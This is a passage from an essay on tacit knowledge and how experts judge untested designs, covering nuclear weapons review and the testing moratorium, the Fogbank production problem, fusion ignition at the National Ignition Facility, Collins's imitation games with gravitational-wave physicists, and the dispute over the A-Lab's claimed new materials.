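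It is hard to say how much of the success came from the reviewers' experience and how much from staying close to designs that already worked. An experienced reviewer probably predicts better than a newcomer, but anyone predicts better when considering only modest changes to a working design. A cautious reviewer also tends to approve such designs, which makes her record look better than it would if she had to judge unusual ones.

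Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. McNamara found that the armed forces relied on the designers' long record of building weapons that worked rather than on statistics, since the laboratories never repeated a test often enough to produce any. A senior designer at Los Alamos told her that his profession had no equivalent of a bar exam, because "the important people were tested by nuclear test experience". In Carlsmith's terms, the outsiders were evaluating the process that produced the design more than the design itself.

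### What a test could settle

Tests almost never gave exactly the yield that the designers had predicted. One interviewee considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield was within 25% of it. Even an experienced designer using a normalised code could therefore be wrong by a margin that would worry most engineers.

The measured yield was itself uncertain. Miller says that nobody ever measured it directly and designers had to infer it from other measurements. Inferring it also took experience. A retired scientist who was adding notes to the data from a 1980s test told McNamara that many things could affect the quality of such data, and that someone who had never worked on a test might not know to allow for them.

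Weapons designers could argue for months over why a test had failed, but they seldom disagreed about whether a weapon had worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi contrast this with the experimenters' regress, in which scientists cannot agree on what a competent experiment ought to find. The interviewees valued testing because even senior designers could not overrule the result. Some remembered that confidence in the computer codes had grown without this check during a pause in testing from 1958 to 1961.

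A successful test did not mean that the designers understood the weapon or that it would always work. According to Miller and colleagues, a third of the designs that entered the American stockpile after 1958 later needed more nuclear tests to resolve a problem. In each case, the laboratory had thought the weapon was reliable and adequately tested. Tests revealed three-quarters of these problems, so the original reviewers and later inspectors had missed them.

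Miller now goes further, writing that "nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests". To certify a weapon, the laboratory had to state its confidence that the weapon would perform as required. Tests contributed to that confidence, but there were never enough to cover the full range of conditions. The laboratories almost never tested a weapon in anything like the way the armed forces would use it. Experts had to judge how much a test of one device, in a hole in the Nevada desert, implied about a slightly different one on a missile.

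### Scratched parts and weapons of the same design

Designers continued to make judgments after a weapon entered production. A nuclear weapon has thousands of parts, and some inevitably get nicked or scratched in the factory. Throwing away or fully testing every damaged part would have cost too much, so the factories reported the damage to the laboratories, where designers decided whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon.

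This kind of paper review was very common. The designer had to imagine from a description how a scratch would affect a detonation that no instrument could observe closely. Most scratches were probably harmless, and she may have been right nearly every time. But the laboratories exploded so few finished weapons that she would hardly ever have found out, so practice may have made her more confident without making her more accurate.

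The factory workers also needed skill. Designers calculated with perfect spheres, but, as one of them remarked, "nothing is truly a sphere", and the size of the imperfections depended on the machinist. Inspectors could measure a machined surface without harming it, but checking some other features meant destroying the part. In one process, workers had to clean a metal surface before bonding another metal to it, and the laboratory had found no instrument as good as the human eye for checking that the surface was clean.

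This made it hard to say when two weapons were the same. A weapon from the factory could differ from the prototype because the factory workers did not know everything the prototype's builders knew. Two weapons from the same drawings could differ if the factory made them years apart, since suppliers close and no two batches of material are identical. A weapon also changes as it ages. The laboratories' policy was to replace a worn part with one that did not differ "significantly" from the original, so somebody had to decide which differences were significant.

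More detailed drawings would have helped only up to a point. Miller and colleagues wrote that nobody had ever produced a perfect specification, and that factory workers learned to bridge the gaps. They described two recent warheads whose yields were lower than experienced designers had predicted from the production specifications. The designers could not explain the shortfall even after accounting for every difference they knew of between the factory's version and the one they had developed. Miller and colleagues concluded that the specifications lacked some important detail of production, but in 1987 they did not know what it was.

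They may have been right, but they inferred a missing detail from a failure to explain the result, and the physics in the codes could have been at fault instead. Miller wrote in 2025 that better experiments and computers have since explained many of the old anomalies. If so, some anomalies that seemed to come from incomplete specifications, or to require an experienced designer's judgment, may have come from gaps in explicit knowledge that people later filled.

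### Livermore's first designs

When Livermore opened, hardly anyone there could review a design in the way the interviewees described. Most of its original core came from a group of about forty people at Berkeley, around twenty of them physicists with recent doctorates. The group had come together to measure hydrogen bomb tests, not to design weapons. Edward Teller, the laboratory's founder, had worked at Los Alamos during the war, but mainly on the idea of a hydrogen bomb rather than the practical problems of an atomic one.

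Los Alamos gave the new laboratory at Livermore access to its files and some technical help. But people at Los Alamos resented Teller's criticism of their laboratory, and the two groups sometimes found it hard to work together in person. A newcomer at Livermore could not count on an experienced designer at Los Alamos to look over her calculations. In its early years, Livermore also seems to have emphasized computer modelling more than Los Alamos did.

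Three Livermore designs in a row failed when tested in 1953 and 1954, even though the physicists who approved them were able and had all the files. We would expect such failures if judging a design takes experience that documents do not contain.

But because the designs were deliberately new, past tests presumably offered little to normalise a calculation against. The case for experience would be much stronger if reviewers at Los Alamos had seen the designs beforehand and predicted that they would fail, but MacKenzie and Spinardi report no such prediction. The failures show that access to documents was not enough to judge a new kind of design, but they leave open whether experience would have been.

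By 1956, four years after it opened, Livermore was "beginning to be trusted" as a design laboratory, as one of its early staff put it, and had several tests of its own to learn from. A later designer thought a newcomer needed five years, which is close to Livermore's four, though this may be a coincidence.

### How far to believe the designers

Many of the people who gave this evidence had a reason to exaggerate. Congress was considering tighter limits on nuclear tests when they spoke, and a designer who said that weapons depended on judgement, and judgement on testing, was also defending his own job. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this objection themselves. They interviewed Miller and also take many of their quotations from the 1987 report, in which he and his colleagues argued for continued testing, so the interviews and the report are not fully independent.

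MacKenzie and Spinardi have two replies. First, the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of judgement. They cite Ray Kidder of Livermore and J. Carson Mark of Los Alamos, both of whom they had interviewed. Second, one might expect the computing specialists to say that the codes were good enough, since this would have made their own work more important. None of them did, and some gave convincing reasons why the codes were not good enough.

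The second reply seems stronger to the extent that the specialists were speaking against their own interest. The first relies on the absence of a denial, which is weaker evidence than a confirmation. But the designers tended to combine two claims: that judging a weapon takes experience, and that the country had to continue testing to keep its weapons reliable. The supporters of a ban help to show that someone could accept the first claim without the second.

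Kidder (1987), in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, rejected the second. Members of Congress had asked Livermore to let him study the question, and Miller and colleagues wrote their report in response to the same request. Kidder reviewed the problems with 14 designs that opponents of a ban often cited. He concluded that the existing weapons deserved a high degree of confidence, and that people could also trust newly made copies without exploding any of them. Miller and colleagues looked at much the same history and concluded that the country would need tests for the foreseeable future. The experts therefore disagreed about how far to trust existing weapons that the laboratories had already tested.

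Miller has since changed his mind about testing, arguing in 2025 that the United States did not need to resume it. He still described the assessment of weapons as a matter of expert judgement, which suggests that his earlier account of judgement was not just an argument for more tests. His interests may have changed too, since the laboratories now receive their money for a programme that replaced testing. Mark Schneider, the critic he was answering, accused the laboratories of having a vested interest in that programme.

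A more basic weakness is that all this evidence comes from what designers said about themselves, and people are often wrong about how they reach their decisions. A direct test would compare the measured yields of a series of designs with the codes' predictions and with the predictions senior designers made after seeing the codes' output. The laboratories may have had the records to do this, but MacKenzie and Spinardi had no access to them. Without such a comparison, we don't know how often the designers' corrections to the codes improved the predictions.

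The designers had also worked mostly on very demanding weapons. Decades of competition between the two laboratories, and the armed forces' wish for smaller and lighter warheads, had pushed designs "near the cliff", where a slight change in conditions could make a weapon fail. Everyone involved agreed that such designs needed experienced judgement. One interviewee said that much of the physics was otherwise "quite forgiving", and a reviewer would need less experience to approve a larger, simpler weapon with room for error.

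## Judging weapons after full tests stopped

Los Alamos exploded a device under the Nevada desert on 23 September 1992, and a moratorium on American nuclear testing took effect eight days later. Since then, designers have had to decide without test explosions whether ageing and repaired weapons would work. They had worked without such tests once before, for about three years, and had become too confident.

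### The pause of 1958 to 1961

The United States voluntarily stopped testing in 1958 but went on designing weapons, so designers relied more on their codes. Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people also came to trust the codes more, although no test had justified it. Some senior staff left towards the end of the pause. One interviewee recalled that people started to believe their calculations, and that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left".

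Many weapons used tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, to strengthen the explosion. About half of any quantity of tritium decays in 12 years, so a weapon in storage slowly changes as it ages. Designers had estimated the effects by calculation. After the pause they began to doubt these estimates, and the government commissioned an underground test to check them. The test showed that the designers had badly underestimated the effects, which cast doubt on many weapons already in service.

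The interviewees who told this story were recalling events from thirty years earlier, and most of them valued testing. Their account shows that judgement had not failed completely, because somebody must have doubted the calculations before anyone would pay for a test. But the doubters could not say how large the error was. By about 1990 the interviewees believed the laboratories understood this problem. They also thought the weapons of 1961 had tolerated errors better than later ones, so a similar mistake in a later weapon might do more harm.

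Confidence may have risen partly because experienced people left. Someone who has watched a code fail is more likely to question its next result. When she retires, the group's average confidence rises, even though the people who remain haven't learned anything.

### The uninvention thesis

Three years into the second pause, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could, in a sense, be uninvented. A group of prominent American defence scholars had compared the discovery of the bomb to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted this for explicit knowledge, since widely copied documents would survive anything short of a social catastrophe. But tacit knowledge can die out if people stop practising and teaching it. Modern archaeologists, for example, had to work out afresh how to chip flint tools, and they cannot be sure that they do it the way people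 did in the Stone Age.

If a country went perhaps two generations without designing or making nuclear weapons, its engineers might similarly have to reinvent much of the bomb, even with the old drawings. MacKenzie and Spinardi did not think this would be impossible, since the engineers would at least know that a bomb could work. The main benefit of losing the knowledge would be delay, giving other countries time to notice the attempt. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, later treated the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons programme for good, along with breaking up its institutions and changing what people think the weapons mean.

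MacKenzie and Spinardi also described accidental uninvention, in which a country keeps its weapons but gradually loses the ability to judge them. People still have to decide whether each change in an ageing weapon matters, but eventually none of them will have taken a design all the way to a full test.

Some weapons designers had the same worry. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss its future. One of them feared that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, especially if the designs were their own or they wanted to please someone in Washington. He suggested that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons. The record of the meeting shows no one disagreeing.

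The thesis therefore predicts that knowledge will fade but confidence may not. This combination is hard to check because a laboratory that can no longer judge its weapons may look just like one that can, as long as the weapons stay in storage.

### Los Alamos without tests

Starting in 1997, McNamara spent six years at Los Alamos observing and working with its weapons staff. When a physicist introduced her to an engineer as an anthropologist, the engineer asked whether anthropologists didn't usually study dinosaurs, then said that he and his colleagues were dinosaurs. In *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, she reports that the laboratory shrank from about 15,600 employees to fewer than 12,500 between 1993 and 1995. From 1993 to 1996, it hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left.

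During the Cold War the laboratories had expected to replace each weapon after 15 to 20 years, but now the ageing weapons had to last indefinitely. The government set up a programme called Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship to replace full tests with simulations, smaller experiments, inspections of weapon parts and further study of old test data. Designers stopped inventing weapons and began assessing existing ones. One told McNamara, "We are assessors", and added that some of his colleagues disliked the idea.

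Experts from the laboratories, the Department of Energy and the military now met once a year to certify that the weapons would work and that no test was needed. A senior designer whom McNamara calls Robert called this "a paper exercise". He accepted that the laboratory still had people who could certify the weapons, but asked who would certify the people who replaced them.

The laboratories tried several ways to preserve what the older staff knew. Los Alamos scanned documents, and Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts, filmed groups of experts talking about old projects. McNamara doubted that such archives could achieve much by themselves. A drawing or memo had been useful to people preparing a particular test, but a reader who had never prepared a test might not know what to do with it. The experts who wanted to record how to run a test admitted that some of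 the technology was already obsolete.

Los Alamos had more success with teaching. Senior designers set up a two-year course for newcomers that ended with a thesis and an oral examination. The lectures covered the physics and included stories about embarrassing failures. One young designer who took the course also worked closely with two of the most respected senior designers, and told McNamara that he was "learning the lore". But hands-on practice was politically difficult to arrange. In 1998 Sandia planned to flight-test a guidance system for a bomb, partly to give its engineers design experience. Critics accused Sandia of evading limits set by Congress, and the project was abruptly cancelled.

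From about 2000 the laboratories also developed a more formal way to state their confidence, by comparing margins with uncertainties. The margin is how far a weapon's expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs. If a component must deliver at least 100 units of energy and the designers expect 130, the margin is 30. The designers can be fairly comfortable if their estimate could be wrong by 10, because the margin is three times the uncertainty, but if it could be wrong by 40, the component might fail.

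This method requires assessors to state the basis for their confidence, so other people can question it. But somebody still has to estimate the uncertainty, including uncertainty from problems nobody has thought of. Designers using the method in 1960 would probably have calculated a reassuring ratio for their ageing weapons, because they would have underestimated the effects of ageing.

Another approach is to design weapons that are easier to judge. In 2006 the government was studying a replacement warhead with very large margins, so that errors in the calculations would matter less. Its nuclear weapons agency described this as a change from "certify what we have built" to "build what we can certify". Overseers may still be able to insist on a design that requires less judgement, even if they cannot become better judges themselves.

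McNamara concluded that the weapons community had proved more resilient than MacKenzie and Spinardi had expected. New people had joined, they cared about the work, and nobody had openly challenged the laboratories' credibility. She thought that political demand for nuclear weapons had done as much as any technical programme to sustain the community. Her findings are good evidence that the profession survived, but much weaker evidence that its judgements remained accurate, since confidence had also held up well between 1958 and 1961. McNamara published the paper through Sandia, so she was not a complete outsider.

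Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, criticised the uninvention thesis more directly in 2007, arguing that no single group of designers holds the knowledge behind a nuclear weapon. That knowledge is spread over many specialities, which depended on testing to different degrees. Some knowledge was lost, but staff also gained new knowledge through practices such as stockpile surveillance, in which they take weapons out of storage, dismantle them and examine their parts. A metallurgist who has spent twenty years doing this may know more about how a weapon ages than anyone did in 1992.

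Sims's argument is persuasive for problems that people can find by inspecting or testing a part. It is less reassuring about how all the parts would behave together in an explosion, which the old designers claimed to have a feel for. McNamara similarly distinguishes the non-nuclear components, most of which engineers can still test separately, from the nuclear ones, which work only as a whole.

By 2025 the laboratories had gone 33 years without a full test. That November the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the tests President Trump had just called for would not involve nuclear explosions. The laboratories are still preparing weapons for production. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog Finds Issues with Program Management of Nuclear Warheads* describes a government review of the W80-4, a refurbished warhead for a new cruise missile. The programme will cost about $13 billion. It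 was scheduled to have its final design review in November 2025 and to finish its first warhead in September 2027.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to passing on knowledge, covering its archives, the protection of secrets and changes in how it teaches people about weapons. The laboratory calls preserving knowledge more important now than ever. This shows that it takes the problem seriously, but outsiders can't judge how good its assessors are from its own magazine.

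### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. American plants made it in the 1980s, and the production line closed in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the weapons, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed to make more Fogbank.

The agency knew that this would be hard. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, the agency had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained. The agency planned to build a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute in case both failed.

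The agency did none of these as planned. The factory opened about a year late, which halved the time available for relearning the process. The agency moved money from the pilot plant to other weapons. It dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. In a review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

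In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It made the material an urgent priority under the name "Code Blue", but that effort also failed, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited.

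Los Alamos published an explanation in 2009, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* draws on this article in reporting that the agency had lost virtually all its institutional knowledge of the material. The original material had depended on an impurity, but its makers had not known that the impurity mattered. The new plant's cleaner process removed it, which caused the bad batches.

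This part of the story is a poor example of lost tacit knowledge, although people often cite Fogbank as one. The original makers had a working process rather than a skill they could have taught. They resemble the laser builders who did not realise their transformer was important. A retired worker could not have told the new team to keep the impurity. At most, someone with long experience might have noticed sooner that the new batches were not right. Keeping the old production line running would have preserved the impurity without anyone understanding it.

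A reviewer comparing the new process with the old records would probably have approved it, and might have welcomed the purer ingredients. The problem became clear when batches failed, and chemists then found the cause. The agency had been producing Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, according to an announcement cited by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Center also reproduced the agency's answers to common questions, which describe the new Fogbank as "as good as, if not better than" the original. If so, people now know explicitly something about making Fogbank that nobody knew in the 1980s.

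Accounts differ on how much of the trouble came from lost knowledge. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the auditors had found bad management, not a lack of technical expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* similarly concluded from the Los Alamos article that the laboratories only had to give Fogbank some emphasis. Both groups were answering supporters of a new warhead, who had cited the loss of Fogbank as a reason to replace the old ones. Bad management explains why the agency had so little time to recover, but not why the batches failed. Even with a great deal of emphasis on Fogbank in 2007, the agency missed its deadline by a year.

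In 2000 the computer models at Los Alamos could not show conclusively that a substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank. The Navy strongly preferred Fogbank because weapons containing it had worked in nuclear tests. By 2007 the models had improved enough for the laboratory to consider the substitute seriously, and the laboratory planned to certify it by the end of 2009. Until then, the Navy had been relying on test results that applied only to weapons made the same way as the tested ones. Nobody could have determined whether new Fogbank met that condition without knowing about the impurity.

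GAO also found that the officer the Air Force had appointed to follow the agency's work on another weapon, the B61 bomb, lacked the technical and managerial expertise to do so. He did not warn the Air Force about significant concerns over the testing of the refurbished bombs. The Air Force did not object that some agreed tests were missing until most of the testing was over and full production was about to begin. It then required more tests, which the agency planned to finish after every refurbished bomb had gone back into service.

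### The attempt to ignite fusion

Nobody can check the laboratories' recent judgements about weapons against full tests, but the laboratories have made similar judgements about an experiment they could run. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore, completed in 2009, fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which crush a peppercorn-sized capsule of hydrogen fuel. If the capsule collapses evenly enough, the fuel fuses, heats itself and releases more energy than the lasers delivered. Livermore calls this ignition. The government paid for the facility mainly to support its weapons programme, and physicists designed the capsules with codes closely related to those used for weapons.

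The simulations indicated that the lasers were powerful enough, and Livermore aimed to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. It fell far short, as the best shots released a few thousand joules of fusion energy, well under 1% of what the lasers had put in.

JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the American government, was less optimistic than the laboratory. It reviewed the plans in 2005 and thought that early success was possible but unlikely. JASON was right, though it had only documents to work from. But it is easier to predict that a complicated experiment will probably not work at first than to list the particular things that will go wrong.

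The experiments gradually supplied that list. The capsules collapsed less evenly than the codes had predicted, and more of the shell mixed into the fuel and cooled it. One cause was the membrane that held the capsule in place, which was less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Designers had expected it to matter little, but it distorted the capsule during the collapse. Physicists changed the laser pulse so that it compressed the fuel less but more stably, and the energy released rose about tenfold. They later changed the capsule material and the shape of the cylinder as well.

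On 8 August 2021 a shot released 1.35 million joules, about 70% of the laser energy and far more than any before it. Livermore then tried to repeat it with what was meant to be the same design, but the best attempt in the following months released only about half as much. Tiny pits and voids in the capsules seem to have been a major reason, and the August capsule had been unusually good. The British group whose copy of a working laser failed may have had the same kind of trouble, since two objects can match the same drawing and still differ in a way that decides whether they work.

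In response, the designers made the experiment more tolerant of flaws by using a slightly thicker capsule and raising the laser energy to 2.05 million joules. In the first shot of this kind, in September 2022, the capsule collapsed unevenly and did not ignite. They then adjusted the balance between the beams. The next attempt, on 5 December 2022, achieved ignition ten years late and released 3.15 million joules.

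By then the laboratory was much better at forecasting. Brian Spears and colleagues at Livermore reported in *Science* in 2025 that, before the December shot, they had put the chance of ignition at more than 70%. Their method combined a very large number of simulations with the results of earlier experiments to account for how much real shots had varied. Weapons designers did a simpler version of this when they normalised a code. The laboratory had been confident and wrong before 2012, when it had no comparable shots to learn from.

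One success cannot show that 70% was the right figure, and the results of later shots still varied. In late 2023 Livermore said it had achieved ignition in four of its last six attempts. Its highest energy yield that year was 3.88 million joules, and in April 2025 it reached 8.6 million.

The facility's failure in 2012 is a poor reason to think that the stockpile would fail. Some of the facility's hardest problems came from its lasers, which weapons do not have. No earlier capsule had ignited, whereas the weapons in the stockpile come from designs that worked in Nevada, so assessors have to judge only how far age and repairs have changed them. The failure is a better reason to doubt simulations of something truly new, including a weapon that differed greatly from anything the laboratories had tested.

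## Who can judge without having built, and when building does not settle the question

The claim that people can judge some designs only by building them makes two assumptions, and both have exceptions. The first is that a person who has never built such a thing cannot judge it well. A sociologist who could not have built a gravitational-wave detector answered questions about them so well that physicists could not tell him from a colleague. The second is that building it gives an answer everyone has to accept. Physicists who had built gravitational-wave detectors argued for years about whether any of them worked.

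### Contributory and interactional expertise

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans use the term contributory expertise for the ability to do the work of a field. The weapons designers who reviewed each other's proposals had it. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk and judge as a field's members do. People gain it through long conversation with those members rather than by doing the work. A coach who never played the sport may have it, and so may the manager of a large engineering project.

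*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) traces the idea partly to an argument about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman who had been severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins concluded that a community needs people who play tennis in order to have a language for talking about it, but that one member can learn the language without ever holding a racket.

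Collins and Evans accept that nobody can learn to do a thing by talking about it. But they argue that a person can learn to understand it that way, and that this understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. They call it interactional expertise and think peer review would be impossible without it. If they are right, a reviewer who has never built anything may need years of talking with practitioners more than she needs a workshop.

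### Passing as a physicist

Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space, produced by events such as collisions between dead stars. Collins first interviewed the physicists looking for them in 1972, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including other sociologists. Collins (2016) writes in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* that he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. But he thought he could make reasonable technical judgements, and in 2005 he tested this.

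A gravitational-wave physicist sent the same seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

The rules helped him, because they banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and the organisers removed obvious signs of style from the answers. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of a book by Collins and Evans, objected to the ban on mathematics. Collins and Evans had argued that physicists do not calculate when they sit in meetings or referee papers, and that many hardly need mathematics at all. The reviewer asked an experimenter in the field, who said that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer also thought that a physicist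 from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could pass the test.

Collins played a more elaborate game in 2015, when he had been less involved with the field for about ten years. He answered eight new questions, and so did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Several groups then marked all the answers without knowing who had written them. The highest possible mark was 32.

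| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from Collins | Marks from social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 11 | 19 |

Scientists from a neighbouring field did much worse than Collins and little better than the social scientists, which is some evidence against Physics World's preferred referee. Two physicists from another university later marked the answers, and they were also poor at telling the specialists from everyone else. But these groups were very small, and a referee often has to check a calculation, which Collins could not have done.

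The marks that Collins gave are more relevant to reviewing than the marks he received. He ranked the groups much as the specialists did, which a newcomer could not do. But he also marked some of the physicists' answers down because his own knowledge was out of date. One question asked why a future detector should go underground. Collins thought the main reason was to escape small changes in gravity caused by moving air, and he was sure that the physicists were wrong. His answer had been correct a decade earlier, but physicists had since decided that ripples in the ground mattered much more. A reviewer with outdated knowledge will confidently reject correct work, which puts her in a worse position than a reviewer who knows she is ignorant.

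Collins and Evans later ran similar games on other subjects. Blind people who pretended to be sighted did much better than sighted people who pretended to be blind. This fits the theory well, because blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, while few sighted people spend much time among the blind.

### Talking about a device and predicting whether it will fail

No player in these games had to predict which device would fail. The 2015 questions came closest. One was how ten times more laser power would change a detector's sensitivity, and another was whether two detector designs would be equally good at measuring a pair of colliding stars. A design review might well raise both. But the answers were marked against what physicists believed rather than how a detector performed, so a player who shared the field's mistakes would have scored well. For example, the experts who told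 the inventors of the TEA laser that it could not work would presumably have passed an imitation game about lasers in 1967.

The results can be reconciled with Collins's finding that nobody learned to build a TEA laser from a middleman who had not built one. The middlemen failed to pass on a practical skill, which Collins and Evans agree talk cannot teach. They also had "all the particulars" of one device, much less than Collins learned from decades of conversation with his physicists.

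An interactional expert's knowledge depends on what practitioners talk about. If the reviewer of the pump had eaten lunch with the fitters for a year, she would probably have heard about the grease. But the glassblower could not have told her that the hand slows as the wall thins, because the glassblower did not know it. Conversation would not have helped with the valve either, because nobody had yet made the joint.

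The source of a claim also matters. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), experts graded chatbots' answers to basic questions about gravitational waves. Ordinary chatbots usually scored between six and nine out of ten. Chatbots that the researchers had supplied with fringe science papers scored two or less, although they used much the same technical language.

### The crystallographers and the A-Lab

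A dispute in chemistry shows more clearly what practical experience adds when people judge from documents. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, makes inorganic powders. Software proposes recipes based on published ones, and robots mix the ingredients, heat them and measure the product with X-rays. Other software determines whether the product contains the intended compound. If less than half of the product is that compound, the laboratory tries another recipe.

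Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described the A-Lab's first campaign in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. They reported that it made 41 of 58 compounds predicted by computer calculations in 17 days. With some human help, the total rose to 43.

Chemists shine X-rays at a powder to identify it. The regularly spaced atoms in a crystal scatter the X-rays strongly at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. In a method called Rietveld refinement, a program adjusts a model of the crystal until the pattern it calculates matches the measured one as closely as possible. A good match doesn't prove that the model is correct, because different crystals can give nearly the same pattern.

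Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), chemists at Princeton and University College London, reviewed the data for all 43 products and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of the materials was new. In some cases the model fit the measurements so poorly that it was meaningless. In others the program had changed the crystal's symmetry while adjusting the model, and nobody had noticed. Often a known compound, or a mixture of known compounds, explained the pattern better than the claimed new one. The A-Lab had identified a few products correctly, but other chemists had already reported them.

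The most common problem was disorder. Two kinds of metal atom can share the positions in a crystal in a regular pattern or at random. Similarly, if black and white floor tiles alternate, the pattern repeats every two tiles, but if they are laid at random, only the grid repeats. In a crystal, the ordered arrangement usually gives extra diffraction peaks or changes the peaks' heights. The A-Lab's targets were nearly all ordered, because the calculations behind them cannot easily represent a random arrangement. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

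They had not designed the A-Lab, but they knew from making and measuring other compounds what to suspect. A chemist who heats three ingredients together expects leftovers and familiar by-products, and rules these out before she claims anything new. She also learns not to trust the usual score for a model's fit. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026), which describes an attempt to automate the method, explains that a wrong model can score well and a right one badly, so expert crystallographers look at the plotted pattern before they accept a result.

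Once Leeman and colleagues had noticed the problems, they could explain them in 29 pages, which suggests that much of what they knew was explicit or became so. They were also reviewing measurements of existing powders, which is easier than judging an untried recipe on paper. The case supports the view that experience with similar things can replace experience with the thing itself, but it does not show that the critics could have predicted which of the 58 compounds the A-Lab would fail to make.

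In January 2026, the A-Lab's team published a correction saying that by "new" they had meant new to the A-Lab's software, "not necessarily new to science" (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data, which left 40 successes out of 57. They then reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and upheld 36 of the 40, but could not settle the other four with X-rays alone. They also changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials". The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, states that the team counts a synthesis as a success if it produces either the ordered compound or a partly disordered version.

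The critics were therefore right about novelty. The two sides disagree about whether the A-Lab made what it set out to make, partly because they use different standards. A known disordered compound can be a failure by Leeman's standard and a success by Szymanski's. They also disagree about the evidence. The critics thought known compounds explained many of the patterns better, while the A-Lab's team found no satisfactory match in any of the 36 cases unless they included the target.

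Many readers had no way to judge this. *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, a review published nine days before the correction, still credited the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds, although the criticism had been in print for 22 months. Software now applies some of the critics' practices. Members of the A-Lab team later helped write *Dara* (2025), a program that compares several explanations of a pattern instead of looking only for the expected one. But the developers of another such tool, *AutoXRD* (2026), describe it as a decision aid, not a replacement for expert review.

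### The experimenters' regress

After the A-Lab made its powders, chemists still disagreed about what the powders were. Collins had found a more persistent disagreement of this kind in 1972, when he visited laboratories trying to detect gravitational waves.

Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, built the first gravitational-wave detectors in the 1960s. Each was a heavy metal bar designed to vibrate very slightly when a wave passed through it. Weber announced that he was detecting far more waves than accepted theories of the universe allowed. Other groups built their own bars and mostly saw nothing.

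Suppose one of these physicists finishes her detector and it records no waves. The detector is bad if strong waves are reaching the Earth, but it may be good if they are not. To find out whether such waves are arriving, she needs a detector she knows is good. But the obvious way to test a detector is to see whether it gives the right result, and physicists disagree about what the right result is. Building more detectors does not break this circle, known as the experimenters' regress, because each new detector raises the same question.

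Collins told Physics Today that he first thought this had ruined his project. About twenty minutes later, it occurred to him that a more interesting question was how the physicists decided.

He answered that they settled it by coming to agree about one another's competence. In Weber's case, the critics had to persuade other physicists that he had made mistakes in his statistics and data handling. Collins and Evans argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that when results conflict in new research, people can choose between them only by judging the experimenters. They add that scientists settle at the same time which theory is correct, which experiments to rely on and who has the necessary skill.

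The physicist and historian Allan Franklin objected in 1994 that the physicists had good reasons that did not depend on knowing whether the waves existed. Weber's critics had sent pulses of known energy into a bar to see whether it responded. Weber had also made plain errors. He once reported that his detector and another laboratory's had responded at the same moments, when the two clocks were set four hours apart. Collins replied that an electrical pulse tests a detector only if a gravitational wave would affect it in a similar way.

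Franklin is persuasive about the clocks, since anyone could check them without a theory of gravity. But an error in one comparison does not prove that all of Weber's results were wrong, and physicists had to decide how much the error should count against the rest. By 1996 they had decided against Weber so firmly that when he published a new paper, Collins asked around and found he was its only reader. But in 2015 Collins and his colleagues found that the screening software of the main online archive for physics papers accepted the paper as normal. Someone who had only the document would have had little reason to doubt it, because it was Weber's reputation that counted against it.

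### Results that are hard to get by mistake

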